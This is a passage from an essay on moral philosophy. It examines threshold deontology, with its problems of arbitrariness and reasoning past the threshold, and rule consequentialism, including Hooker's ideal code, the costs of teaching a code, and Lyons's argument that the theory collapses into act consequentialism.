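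Alexander raises this objection with a harsher example. He assumes that torturing an innocent person becomes permissible when it would save 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden a bomb near 99 hostages, and the police have caught his innocent mother. They trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which brings the number to 100, and then torture the mother until her son reveals where the hostages are. The man was already near enough for the blast to injure him, so the police may have made him safer by putting him in danger of death, since this allowed the torture that led them to the bomb. They could not have asked him to move, because volunteers cannot count toward the 100. If they did, a crowd could make torture permissible by choosing to join the hostages.

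Cook replies that the police had no right to lure the man, because they used him as a means to make torture permissible. But he accepts that, once they had lured him there, they could permissibly torture the mother. That result is still strange. If the man had taken a wrong turn and ended up near the bomb by himself, nobody would have used him, but the mother would still have lost her protection because of a stranger's mistake.

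In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has 100 hostages in different places, each with a bomb. The police torture his mother on live television until he tells them where one hostage is. Now only 99 are in danger, which is too few to justify torture, so apparently the police must stop. The torture has then saved a single life, which nobody thought could justify it. Cook answers that the police should carry on, because the torture is justified from start to finish by saving all 100. If the terrorist stops talking after giving up fifty locations, the torture was never permissible.

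That is a sensible way to treat one continuous act, but it makes the past matter in an odd way. A second police force that finds only 99 hostages at the outset may not begin, while the first may continue, even if each could save the same 99 people by inflicting the same further pain.

### Why there and not somewhere else

These cases all depend on there being an exact threshold, and critics say that any choice of one is arbitrary. Why 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000? The philosopher Anthony Ellis develops this objection in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. Terrorists will kill some hostages unless I murder an innocent person. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. Ellis supposes that threshold deontologists think Act 1 wrong and Act 400 right. They then seem committed to four claims:

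1. There is some number at which the murder becomes right.
2. Nobody can specify that number except arbitrarily.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The four claims cannot all be true. Ellis thinks the second is true because the two things we are supposed to weigh have no common measure. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder doesn't depend on any goal, whereas the reason to save the hostages comes from the goal of reducing harm. He contrasts this with speeding to get a heart attack patient to hospital. Nobody can say exactly how serious the emergency has to be to justify speeding, but speed limits and the fast drive to the hospital are both meant to reduce the risk of death and injury, so we know what to compare.

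The most popular reply is that the threshold is vague. Losing any particular hair does not make a man bald, and perhaps the murder becomes right gradually, with no exact cutoff. Ellis answers that vagueness does not solve the problem. The boundary between red and orange is vague, but it has to fall within a certain part of the spectrum. Nothing similar explains why the murder should become right roughly between 50 and 60 lives rather than between 7 and 20.

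Ellis is right about vagueness, but his argument about measures seems to prove too much. If the wrongness of breaking promises does not depend on a goal, then a promise to have lunch and the life of a drowning child have no common measure either. Yet nobody thinks it arbitrary to break the promise and save the child. So people can sometimes compare the two kinds of consideration, at least when the difference is huge. This gives threshold deontologists some support, though it does not help them decide whether the threshold should be fifty lives or 1,000.

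Cook tries to locate the threshold by asking people. He replaces the single threshold with a range. Between Act 50 and Act 100, for example, a person might be permitted either to commit the murder or to refuse, and would have to commit it only beyond Act 100. The range begins where people on average become unsure what to do, and ends where they become sure again. Cook thinks this is not arbitrary, because moderate deontology (his name for the view) is meant to systematise common sense.

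This makes the threshold depend on who is asked. Cook accepts that it could differ between cultures, and doubts that any one culture has all the right answers. He leaves out people with strongly absolutist or consequentialist intuitions because they do not share common sense. Ellis had already objected to appeals to agreement, arguing that people must be able to judge their own group's morality. He wrote that it would be "an utterly bizarre mystery" if everybody agreed on a threshold of fifty and nobody could say why.

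Moore's defence is more promising. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he argues that people find thresholds arbitrary because they misunderstand what happens below them. On his view, the more stringent duty prevails in every case, and the threshold is the point at which the duty to prevent the deaths becomes more stringent than the duty not to kill. The threshold is therefore not an extra device added to escape counterexamples. Moore adds that "stringency" needs an account that does not assume the answer. Without one, his view is very close to Ross's, with much more weight on the duty not to kill.

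Ellis would solve the problem by giving up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves. He suggests that we think of moral requirements as an extension of the law, with the same aims, covering conduct that courts and police are unsuited to control. A legislature setting a speed limit can work out from its aim roughly where the limit should be, and may pick any figure within that range. We could set moral thresholds in the same way if the moral code had an aim. Ellis only sketches this theory, but rules chosen for an aim outside themselves are much closer to rule consequentialism than to deontology.

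### Past the threshold

The formula also leaves open how to reason once h exceeds T(w). Suppose again that killing becomes permissible at 1,000 lives. Killing one bystander will save 1,000 people, and killing a second will save two more. If ordinary consequentialist reasoning applies past the threshold, I should kill both, because two lives are more than one. But on an ordinary day I would not be permitted to kill the second bystander to save two people, and killing him now does nothing to prevent the disaster that removed his protection.

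The alternative is to require each killing to pass its own threshold. That protects the second bystander, but it raises a question about another of Alexander's cases, in which the police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister because they aren't sure that torturing one will be enough. Saving the 100 hostages justifies one torture but not two. Have the police violated the rights of both siblings or of only one, and if one, which? Presumably both can complain, since the police were not permitted to torture both and had no reason to count either one as the permitted victim.

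Threshold deontology looks more like consequentialism when the threshold slides, so that each killing has its own. Amartya Sen argued in 1982 that a theory can judge outcomes while giving special importance to the agent's own part in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts as this kind of consequentialism.

In simple cases, I would do just what the formula permits if I minimised harm but gave extra weight to my own wrongs, counting a wrong w, including what it does to the victim, as harm of size T(w). Let H be the total harm if I do nothing. If I commit a wrong that averts harm h, the harm from other causes falls to H − h. Adding my own wrong makes the total H − h + T(w), which is less than H exactly when h > T(w).

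The weighted consequentialist and the deontologist disagree about Thomson's repentant surgeon, who can reduce his own murders from five to one by operating. If each of his murders counts as T(w), letting the five die counts as 5 × T(w) and operating as only T(w), so the weighted consequentialist tells him to operate. The deontologist forbids it. The two agree again only if the extra weight is limited to wrongs he would commit now.

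A consequentialism adjusted in this way no longer gives everyone a common aim. Each of us would have to think that killing one person ourselves is worse than the other killing several hundred. The same method works on much stricter theories. Martin Peterson (2008) explains how a consequentialist could reproduce Kant's ban on lying by giving a high value to telling the truth and a low one to lying. If even Kant's theory can be recast as a kind of consequentialism, it is no special problem for threshold deontologists that theirs can be too.

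### Whether the view is still deontology

Saul Smilansky argued in 2003 that "moderate deontology" is a misnomer. Suppose that terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. Smilansky allows that punishing the innocent person may be the right decision, but says that whoever makes it is not deciding as a deontologist. In his view, someone who sometimes lets constraints override consequences and sometimes does the reverse is a pluralist, and common-sense morality is pluralist too.

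Cook replies that the mixture is far from even. If it takes fifty lives to justify a murder, as Nagel suggested, then constraints outweigh consequences by something like fifty to one, and in ordinary life people who accept the view will keep the rule without thinking about consequences. Cook concedes that a theory with low thresholds might deserve Smilansky's label. But it seems odd that the choice between a threshold of five and one of fifty should determine whether a theory is deontological.

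Cook's other argument, which does not depend on frequency, is that breaking a constraint remains wrong to some extent even when it is right overall. Someone who tortured an innocent person to save a whole city from torture would still owe that person an apology, whereas someone who refused to torture one person to save one other would have nothing to apologise for.

Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, develops this idea with two cases. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, can save 10,000 people by giving a million dollars to a charity. Janik can save 10,001 people from a bomb, but only by killing an innocent bystander who has the detonator inside him. Suppose both ought to act. We would admire Claudia for giving the money gladly and with pride, but we would worry about Janik's character if he felt that way about killing the bystander.

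Johnson thinks Janik should feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic-remorse, in which guilt and anguish accompany the knowledge that one had to act. She does not think Janik has done wrong, but she thinks the constraint still binds him, because anyone who killed the bystander without such remorse would fail to respect the bystander. This is her answer to Alexander, who objects that threshold deontologists treat people as resources for others once the threshold is reached. Tragic-remorse resembles the compunction that Ross expected from someone who rightly breaks a promise, and it describes how a decent person would feel. But a consequentialist could also approve of it, since people who could kill without remorse would be dangerous.

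Johnson therefore also argues that respect for persons itself requires a threshold. Respecting people includes considering them in one's deliberations when one's choice will affect them, as well as not lying to them or killing them. Johnson thinks that an absolutist in Janik's position was not really deliberating about the 10,001 people if no number of them could have changed his decision, even if he says he thought about them. So there must be some number that would change it. The number need not be small, because most deontologists think that doing harm is more serious than allowing it, which is why a surgeon still may not kill one patient to save five.

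This is the best attempt to derive thresholds from something deontologists already believe, but an absolutist can resist it. The lives of the 10,001 people would settle what Janik should do if he could stop the bomb without killing anyone, and they give him a strong reason to look for another way. Perhaps respect requires no more attention to them than that. Johnson's conclusion also requires that people be able to affect the decision even when a constraint stands in the way, which the absolutist denies.

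### Peterson's mixed theory

If Smilansky is right, it might be better to drop the word "deontology" and defend a mixture openly. In 2025 Martin Peterson proposed a view he calls dutilitarianism, on which whether an act is right or wrong depends on both consequences and duties. In *How to make progress in moral theory?*, Seidel (2026) sets out and criticises Peterson's argument.

Peterson treats moral theories like voters, each of which ranks the available acts, and asks how to combine their rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such voting method can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions together. The combined ranking should be complete and consistent, it should rank one act above another if every theory does, and how it ranks two acts should depend only on how the theories rank those two. Peterson shows that, with at least three acts, any mixture of theories that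 meets these conditions has a "dictator", a single theory whose preferences the mixture always follows.

An example with three acts, A, B and C, shows how this happens. Suppose that a utilitarian theory ranks A above B, a duty theory ranks B above A, and the mixture follows the utilitarian theory. Suppose also that both theories rank B above C. The mixture must then rank B above C, and therefore A above C, even if the duty theory ranks C above A. If the mixture ranked A and B equal instead, A would still come out above C. The mixture's ranking of A and C depends only on how the two theories rank those two acts, so it must follow the utilitarian theory on A and C every time. By similar steps, it must follow the utilitarian theory on every pair of acts.

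A mixture with a dictator does not look like much of a compromise. To avoid this result, Peterson gives up the demand for a complete ranking and accepts that rightness comes in degrees, so an act on which the two theories disagree may be partly right and partly wrong. This would describe Janik's choice accurately, but Janik still has to decide what to do. Carlson, another critic, has questioned whether rightness can come in degrees at all. Seidel points out that anyone who shares these doubts can treat Peterson's argument as a reason to reject the mixture.

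Seidel's main objection is that a dictator need not be a problem. Someone whose vote always matched the result of an election might be predicting it perfectly without influencing it. Similarly, a mixed theory might always agree with a utilitarian one about which acts are right, yet hold that some of them are right because they fulfil a duty. Two theories can indeed give the same verdicts and differ about what makes acts right, but in Seidel's example the duties explain an act's rightness only where the act is already right on the utilitarian theory. Where the duties conflict with the utilitarian theory, the mixed theory follows the utilitarian one, so someone who adopted it to avoid operating in Transplant would still have to operate.

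Ross and the threshold deontologists can avoid Arrow's result in a different way, because they don't rely on rankings alone. A ranking shows that 1,001 units of good are better than 1,000, and that a million are better than 1,000, but not that the second difference is far greater. Ross's verdict about the promise depends on the size of the difference, and so does the formula h > T(w). Arrow's result does not apply to a theory that can compare how serious a wrong is with how much harm it averts, but Ellis says nobody can make that comparison.

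## How rule consequentialism chooses its rules

Threshold deontologists struggle to say how many lives justify breaking a rule, because on their view the rule has no aim from which to work out the answer. Rule consequentialists have such an aim, because they choose the ideal code for its results. But the good a code does depends on whether people obey it perfectly, believe in it but sometimes fail to live up to it, or learn it badly as children. Rule consequentialists first asked what would happen if everybody obeyed, and have since moved towards more realistic questions.

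### Berkeley's fixed laws

Berkeley's *Passive Obedience* (1712) grew out of three discourses in which he argued to students at Trinity College Dublin that subjects may never rebel against their government. He argues that God, being good and lacking nothing, must want the well-being of all people, in all nations and ages. God could promote it either by telling each person to do whatever seems best for the public on each occasion, or by laying down fixed laws for everyone.

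Berkeley rejects the first method partly because nobody can work out all the results of an action in time to use them. He also objects that nobody could judge anybody else's conduct under this method. A man who killed his father might have had his reasons, and others could not check them because his rule would be "buried in his own Breast". Berkeley concludes that God must have chosen fixed laws, and that we can find them by asking which rules would promote everyone's well-being if everyone always followed them. He thinks the rules against perjury, theft and adultery pass this test, and so does the rule against resisting the supreme power, because life without government would be miserable.

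Berkeley's rules are as strict as Kant's. He says that people may not break a prohibition even to save their country from the greatest evils. If people could break rules whenever the public good seemed to require it, he argues, they would be judging case by case again, and the rules would exist only in name. He compares moral laws with gravity, which God would not suspend for a prince falling off a precipice, even if the welfare of a kingdom depended on the prince's life.

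So a theory that chooses rules by their results can end up with absolute rules. But Berkeley's test makes such rules too easy to justify. He says that obedience to government promotes well-being if everyone practises it together with all the other virtues. In that world there would be no tyrants and no reason to rebel. His test shows that obedience would do no harm among the virtuous, but it doesn't show that a subject should obey a ruler who is murdering people.

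### From obeying a code to accepting it

Later versions left out God but still depended on what would happen if everyone obeyed the rules. In 1959, the American philosopher Richard Brandt was among those who formulated the theory in terms of compliance, so that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would do the most good if people complied with them. Tim Mulgan, whose definitions Tobia quotes, contrasts this with a version based on what would happen if everyone accepted the rules. People who accept a rule are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and resent others who break it, but they may still misapply it or give in to temptation.

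The difference can change which rule is best. Suppose we have to choose between "drive as fast as is safe" and a speed limit. If everyone complied perfectly with the first rule, nobody would crash or waste time. But most drivers who accepted it would overestimate their own skill, so accepting the speed limit would probably be better.

Accepting a rule also has effects beyond those of obeying it. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020), Hooker gives the example of a rule forbidding parents to take a special interest in their own children. The rule would distress many parents before they had done anything to follow it, and some could follow it only by suppressing their affection. A test based only on the results of compliance would miss these harms.

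The economist John Harsanyi thought that effects of this kind separated rule utilitarianism from act utilitarianism. Brandt and the philosopher David Lyons had tried to show that the two theories were equivalent. In *Rule Utilitarianism and Decision Theory* (1977), Harsanyi tested this claim with a mathematical model and concluded that it was false, mainly because of what he called the expectation effect and the incentive effect. He illustrated them with promise-keeping. Suppose I promise to pay my neighbour for painting my fence. Once she has painted it, an act utilitarian in my position would ask whether the money could do more good elsewhere. If she knows that I will ask this, she cannot count on being paid (the expectation effect) and has less reason to paint the fence at all (the incentive effect). More of this kind of work gets done in a society that accepts a firm rule about keeping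 promises.

This is a good argument for having the rule, but a weaker one for keeping a particular promise when nobody will ever find out, since a secret breach doesn't change anyone's expectations. Harsanyi's answer is that each rule utilitarian should choose as if for all of them. An act utilitarian takes other people's behaviour as given and looks for the best response to it, whereas a rule utilitarian looks for the strategy that would be best if every utilitarian used it.

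### What it costs to teach a code

Even the acceptance test is incomplete, because it starts from a society that already accepts the code. Brandt pointed out in the 1960s that people have to teach and learn the rules. Hooker's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule consequentialism uses two codes to show why this matters. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding. Code B is more complicated and demanding, but does more good once people accept it.

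| | Value once accepted | Cost of teaching | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | n | 1 | n − 1 |
| Code B | n + 5 | 7 | n − 2 |

Once people accept it, Code B does 5 more units of good than Code A, but getting them to accept it costs 6 more units, so Code A is better by 1. In general, it is worth making a code more ambitious only if the extra good exceeds the extra cost of teaching it. Code B would have been better if its teaching cost had been below 6.

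The cost of teaching a moral code depends on what the pupils already believe. If we counted the cost of changing adults' minds, a non-sexist code would be costly to teach in a society that had brought people up to think women should be subservient to men, so the existing prejudice would count in favor of keeping sexist rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory might also recommend one code for Michigan in the 1960s and another for Mississippi, where more people would have had to give up racist rules. So Hooker imagines teaching each code to new generations of children, who have no moral code yet and care mostly about themselves and a few other people. These costs recur because every generation starts out equally selfish.

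It is harder to say who the teachers are. If they already accept the ideal code, somebody must have taught it to them. If they do not, their own beliefs will interfere with their teaching, and the calculation must again account for old prejudices. The simplest reply is that the story about children is a way of comparing codes, not a plan for schools. But the comparison still depends on how hard each code would be to teach, and that depends partly on the teachers.

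### Hooker's formula

The best-known modern version of the theory comes from Brad Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). In outline, it says:

1. An act is wrong if and only if the ideal code forbids it.
2. The ideal code is the one with the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, come to accept it.
3. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off, and the calculation includes all the costs of getting people to accept the code.
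4. If several codes tie for the greatest expected value, the ideal code is the one closest to conventional morality.

A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a code has a 40% chance of producing five units of good and a 60% chance of doing three units of harm, its expected value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3, or 0.2. The probabilities are those that the available evidence supports. Hooker judges codes by their expected results instead of their actual ones because he ties wrongness to blame. Someone who acts wrongly without an excuse deserves blame, but nobody deserves blame for following rules whose bad results no one could have foreseen.

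The tie-breaking clause rests on the claim that social change usually has unexpected results, that these are more often bad than good, and that bigger changes bring more unexpected results. The clause is also useful in practice because estimates of a whole code's value are so rough that many codes will look equally good. On this theory, people should change conventional morality only where they can expect an improvement.

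### Why about 90%

Hooker takes "the overwhelming majority" to mean about 90% of people. Readers may wonder why a theory about an ideal code does not assume that everyone accepts the code.

If everybody accepted the rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking so deeply that nobody ever broke them, and everybody knew this, there would be no thieves to punish or deter. A rule about punishing thieves would do no good, but teaching it to children would still take time and effort, so the best code for that world would leave it out. The same is true of any other rule for dealing with people who have no moral motivation. If we applied this code to our own world, we would have no rules for dealing with criminals.

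Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, explain the 90% acceptance rate as a compromise. It should be close to 100%, because moral rules are meant for everyone, but low enough that the calculation includes the problems caused by wrongdoers. They apply the rate to every social group, so the test includes the burden of teaching the rules to the rich as well as the poor. The rules also apply to the remaining 10%. Under the theory, people who reject the code are mistaken, and the calculation includes them to work out how to treat them.

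Nothing makes 90% better than 89% or 91%, and Hooker and Fletcher admit that their reasons for choosing it are not conclusive. Other philosophers have disputed whether the theory should use any fixed percentage. Mulgan and Dale Miller, among others, avoid choosing one by asking which code it would be best to teach to everybody. They expect some people to learn a slightly different code, others to learn the right one without caring enough to follow it, and a few to reject morality altogether. This seems an improvement, since how many people accept a code should depend on what the code is like. Perhaps 95% of people would accept a code that is easy to learn, and only half would accept a very demanding one.

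### What the ideal code contains

The two-code example helps explain why the ideal code will look familiar. Each added rule or complication has to do enough good to outweigh the burden of teaching it. People can remember and distinguish only so many rules, so the ideal code has to be fairly short and simple. Prohibitions on physical attack, theft, lying and promise-breaking are among the rules most likely to be worth teaching, because they protect people from serious and common harms.

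The code will also require some positive acts. Children need someone who knows them well to take responsibility for them over many years, and their parents are usually the most inclined to do so. Hooker therefore expects the code to require parents to give priority to their own children, even though some of their time and money would do more good elsewhere. He makes a similar argument for giving some priority to one's friends. The code will also include a general duty to do good for others.

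The limit on this last duty comes from motivation rather than memory. Children begin by caring mostly about themselves, so the larger the sacrifices for strangers, the harder it is to teach children to make them. Many utilitarians, following Sidgwick, have also thought that people can care strongly about a few others or weakly about everybody, but not strongly about everybody. If so, people raised to be perfectly impartial would not care very much about anyone. Hooker concludes that the code can require sacrifices that are significant when added up over a person's life, but no greater.

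This may not be the right limit. The review of *Ideal Code, Real World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the case of Molly, who could save hundreds of children from going blind by giving her entire fortune to Oxfam. On Hooker's view she apparently may keep much of it. But the code also contains a disaster rule, and hundreds of children going blind would seem to be a disaster. Hooker answers that the limit on sacrifice applies to the disaster rule too. This is consistent, but it means that preventing a disaster can justify breaking my promise to you, at your expense, even though it could not require me to give up everything I own.

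### When the rules conflict

A code with several rules will sometimes require a person to do incompatible things. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, imagines a series of cases in which you can prevent a harm only by breaking a promise to celebrate your friend's birthday. The harm gradually increases from tiny in the first case to disastrous in the last. Most people would say that you should keep the promise in the first case and break it in the last, and that somewhere in the middle it is hard to know what to do.

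Rule consequentialism gives roughly the same answers. Only the rule about promises applies to the tiny harms. For the very large harms, the disaster rule also applies and overrides the other rules. Hooker thinks what counts as a disaster depends on the rule at stake. A small disaster is enough to justify breaking a small promise, but stealing requires a larger one, and seriously injuring an innocent person requires a much larger one. This is very close to the threshold T(w), which rises with the seriousness of the wrong. Woodard sees an advantage for rule consequentialists, who can explain why preventing harm sometimes comes first, since a code with a disaster rule does more good than one without. Other moderate views have no comparable explanation.

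In principle, the theory could also determine where each threshold should be. If it is too low, people will fear that others may harm them in any minor emergency, and if it is too high, people will let too many disasters happen. The fear and the disasters both reduce well-being, so they can be compared, whereas Ellis said deontologists could not compare the wrongness of murder with the number of lives saved. But nobody has made the calculation, and Hooker accepts that the boundary is vague.

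According to Hooker, someone who has accepted the ideal code is more averse to breaking some of its rules than others. When rules conflict and no disaster threatens, such a person would break a small promise to prevent a huge loss to somebody, but would not break a solemn promise to prevent a small loss. When the considerations are more evenly balanced, people have to use their judgment, and there may be no determinate answer.

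Eggleston (2007), in *Conflicts of Rules in Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that this does not solve the problem. In his example, a man called Mike can either act against corruption or keep up a child's expensive private treatment, and by stipulation the two acts have comparable results. To rely on judgment here, Mike needs something to judge by. If he asks which act would do more good, he is reasoning like an act consequentialist. If he asks which duty feels weightier, he may get an answer, but it is unclear whether that answer has anything to do with the results of accepting the code.

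The most promising reply is that the code includes the weights of reasons. Woodard points out that rules in the code have two functions. The rule about promises identifies a kind of reason, and that reason is present throughout the birthday series, even when you ought to break the promise. There is likewise a reason to prevent harm in every case, however small the harm. The disaster rule marks the cases in which the reason to prevent harm outweighs the reason to keep the promise, without adding another reason. If the code includes the strength of reasons as well as the reasons themselves, teaching it means teaching children to mind some things more than others, and we can compare sets of weights by their results. Ross offered no deeper explanation of why not harming people normally matters more than helping them. A rule consequentialist can say that people are better off when everyone has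 been brought up to mind harming others more than failing to help.

This reply works for conflicts where one side clearly outweighs the other, but not for Mike's. Ranking every possible pair of duties would make the code very long, so by the theory's own test it is probably better to leave close cases open. But someone who has to decide a close case then gets no more help from rule consequentialism than from Ross.

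### Arguments for the theory

Berkeley held that a rule binds even when breaking it would do more good, because God decreed it. The public good only helps us discover what God has decreed. *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (Hooker, 2026) still discusses divine command theory among the possible arguments for rule consequentialism. Philosophers seeking a secular argument have mostly appealed to good results, hypothetical agreement, or fit with our moral convictions.

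The appeal to good results starts from the idea that consequences are what matter. Judging acts one at a time leads people to make bad decisions, so a consequentialist should judge them by rules instead. Act consequentialists can reply that this supports using rules only as a decision procedure, which they already accept.

Hooker thinks this reply has an awkward consequence. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and you say so, because act consequentialists recommend a rule against lying and you can see no disaster that a lie would prevent. The truth annoys her, and a lie would have had slightly better results. A rule consequentialist would find nothing to blame you for. Act consequentialists must say that you decided correctly but acted wrongly, as they do of the surgeon who refuses to operate. Whether anyone should blame you is a separate question that depends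 on whether blaming you would do any good. Hooker admits that the act consequentialist's answers are consistent, but he finds them extremely counterintuitive.

Even if Hooker is right about this, the argument can persuade only people who already think that results are what matters in morality. It gives deontologists no reason to accept that starting point.

Some philosophers try to avoid this problem with arguments from hypothetical agreement, which base the rules on what people would choose under fair conditions. Harsanyi imagined choosing without knowing which person in society you are. If you have an equal chance of being any of N people, your expected well-being is their total well-being divided by N. If you were self-interested, you would therefore choose the code with the highest average well-being, which also has the highest total when the population size is fixed. Brandt preferred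 to imagine people who know all the facts, have ordinary selfish and altruistic concerns, and have roughly equal bargaining power. Derek Parfit later gave a version that starts from Kant's ethics.

These arguments depend heavily on how we describe the choice. In *Decision Theory*, Eggleston (2017) discusses Harsanyi's argument together with one by Rawls, who defended utilitarianism in 1955 but later turned against it. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but he thought they would reject utilitarian principles in favour of ones that protected them, because they would not risk ending up among the worst off. If he is right, people under fair conditions might not choose the code with the best results.

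Hooker defends rule consequentialism mainly by its fit with our moral convictions. Most of us are confident that it is wrong to assault people, steal or break promises for a slight gain in total well-being, that we may give some priority to our families, and that we should break a promise to prevent a disaster. Rule consequentialism supports all these convictions and traces them to a single impartial principle. Ross's list of duties fits them about equally well, but Ross has to assume each duty separately. Hooker argues that if two theories fit our convictions equally well, we should prefer the one that assumes less and explains more. He never assumes that consequences are what ultimately matters, so a deontologist can take his argument seriously.

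Susan Wolf and David Copp have suggested another approach, on which morality is a social practice whose point is to make life go better for the people in it. Wolf adds that one can accept this as the point of the practice without making it the point of one's own life, much as Rawls's judge can apply the law without aiming at the legislator's goals. Hooker agrees with this picture, but he thinks it too needs support, which has to come from how well it fits with our other beliefs.

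Hooker's case therefore depends almost entirely on how well rule consequentialism fits our moral convictions. He claims that a theory which clashes badly with them cannot be justified to us, but not that agreement with them proves a theory true, since the convictions might be mistaken. Unlike Harsanyi's case, his gets weaker whenever the code with the best results includes a rule that most people would find unacceptable or omits one they are sure of.

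## Whether rule consequentialism collapses into judging each act by its results

Hooker's case for rule consequentialism depends on the ideal code containing rules that most people already believe in, such as a plain rule against stealing. Critics in the 1950s and 1960s argued that the ideal code could not contain such rules. If people choose rules only for their results, the critics said, they will keep adding exceptions until the rules require exactly what act consequentialism requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s thought that rule consequentialism could not survive this objection and its relatives, so they saw no need to consider others.

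### Lyons's argument

David Lyons set out the argument in his book *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). It works against versions of the theory that choose rules by what would happen if people complied with them, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The ideal code is the set of rules that would do the most good if people complied with it.
2. Suppose the code contains the rule "don't steal", and that in some situation, S, stealing would do more good than not stealing.
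3. Compare this rule with "don't steal, except in situations like S". People who comply with the second rule behave just like people who comply with the first, except in S, where they do more good. So the second rule is better, and the first does not belong in the ideal code.
4. The same reasoning applies to every other rule, and to every situation in which breaking it would do more good.
5. Once nobody can improve the code any further, it requires exactly the acts that act consequentialism requires.

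"Situations like S" has to cover everything that affects the results, including what other people are doing. If one person cutting across a lawn does no harm but a hundred would kill the grass, the best rule forbids the shortcut only when enough other people are taking it.

If the argument works, rule consequentialists lose their answer to Transplant. The ideal code would forbid doctors to kill their patients except when secretly killing one would save five and have no other important effects, so the surgeon would have to operate. The code would also be pointless, because a single instruction to do whatever has the best results would replace its endless exceptions.

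### Smart's almanack

A rule consequentialist could refuse to add the exceptions. J. J. C. Smart had attacked this response nine years before Lyons's book, in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), where "extreme" means act utilitarianism and "restricted" means rule utilitarianism. He imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. It is sensible to follow such a rule if you are in a hurry or suspect that you are biased. But suppose you have worked out the consequences, have complete faith in your impartiality, and know that breaking the rule this time will prevent some avoidable misery. Smart calls following the rule in that case "superstitious rule-worship".

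Smart takes his best illustration from John Stuart Mill, who compared moral rules to the nautical almanack, the book of tables that saves sailors from working out the positions of the stars. Smart points out that the almanack always agrees with the full calculation, whereas moral rules have exceptions. So he imagines a world in which the sun and planets occasionally behave irregularly and the almanack is right only 99% of the time. A sailor who has no time to calculate, or who doubts his own arithmetic, should still use it. But a sailor who has done the calculation and is sure of it would be foolish to steer by the almanack.

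Smart thought that ordinary moral opinion was partly superstition and partly confusion, and he wanted to know how people ought to think. Pointing out that most people think promises bind even when breaking them would do more good therefore does not answer him. In one of his cases, he promises a friend who is dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart concludes that he ought to give the money to the hospital, though he admits that in practice he would probably keep his word. He also thinks that if other people found out, it would be rational for them to condemn him for breaking the promise.

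Lyons and Smart together pose a dilemma for rule consequentialists. If the rules allow exceptions whenever breaking them would have better results, the rules are unnecessary, but if they don't, following them in those cases is irrational.

### A thousand chances to steal

The usual reply is to reject the third step of Lyons's argument, which assumes that adding an exception to a rule changes only what people do in the situations the exception describes. But modern rule consequentialists choose a code by the results of teaching it and having people accept it, and an exception has other effects once people have learned it. Thieves can persuade themselves that it applies when they merely want something, and owners who know this feel less secure. Each new exception also makes the rule harder to teach.

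Suppose, for example, that people will have 1,000 chances to steal. Ten of the thefts would each do 20 units of good overall, and the other 990 would each do 8 units of harm. If everyone keeps a simple rule against stealing, they miss out on 10 × 20, or 200 units. Now suppose we teach them "don't steal unless stealing would do more good". They spot all ten beneficial cases and gain the 200 units, but they also steal in some of the other 990 cases, wrongly believing that the exception applies.

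| Share of the 990 cases in which people misuse the exception | Harm from misuse | Net effect of teaching the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 396 | −196 |
| 2.5% | 198 | +2 |
| 1% | 79 | +121 |

At 5% misuse, the simple rule is much better, although it forbids ten thefts that would have done good. At 1%, the rule with the exception is better. The break-even rate is 200 ÷ (990 × 8), or about 2.5%.

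The table leaves out the burden of teaching the exception and the harm from lost trust, both of which favour the simple rule. If teaching the exception took 50 units, and people spent another 100 units' worth of money and worry protecting their property, the exception would do worse than the simple rule even at 1%. The table also rests on the generous assumption that people would recognise every beneficial theft.

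Some exceptions are also easier to abuse than others. "Unless it would do more good" is easy to abuse, because the thief judges how much good the theft would do. "Unless somebody will die otherwise" is much harder to abuse, since someone who takes a boat to reach a drowning woman can usually see that she is drowning, and so can everybody else. So the ideal code will probably contain a few clear exceptions like this one, which most people already accept.

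This is a good reply to Lyons, but it depends on facts about people. If they became better at resisting temptation, more exceptions would do more good than harm, and the ideal code would move closer to act consequentialism, perhaps without ever reaching it. Harsanyi's neighbour, who paints a fence in return for a promise of payment, cannot rely on someone who will pay only if the money has no better use, even if that person never makes a mistake. So even flawless judges might do better with a firm rule about promises.

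The transplant case is more worrying. Patients would fear surgeons who accepted an exception for organ transplants, because everybody would know the rule even if each operation stayed secret. This is a strong reason to leave the exception out of the code for real surgeons, who make mistakes and have favourites. But if surgeons were infallible and completely impartial, the exception would save five people for each one it killed. A patient who did not know whether he would one day need an organ might welcome it. Perhaps people would still be afraid, and the healthy would avoid hospitals. But if they got used to the exception, the rule consequentialist would have to accept that the surgeon may kill the young man.

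Hooker's theory is protected from some of these possibilities. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, quotes a 2005 version that leaves out any generations born after a development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to learn. So a future drug that helped children learn a thousand exceptions would not affect what is wrong now. That seems reasonable, since people today have to manage without the drug. But if only the difficulty of learning exceptions prevents the collapse, rule consequentialism differs from act consequentialism in practice because of people's limitations.

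### Keeping the rules and judging the acts

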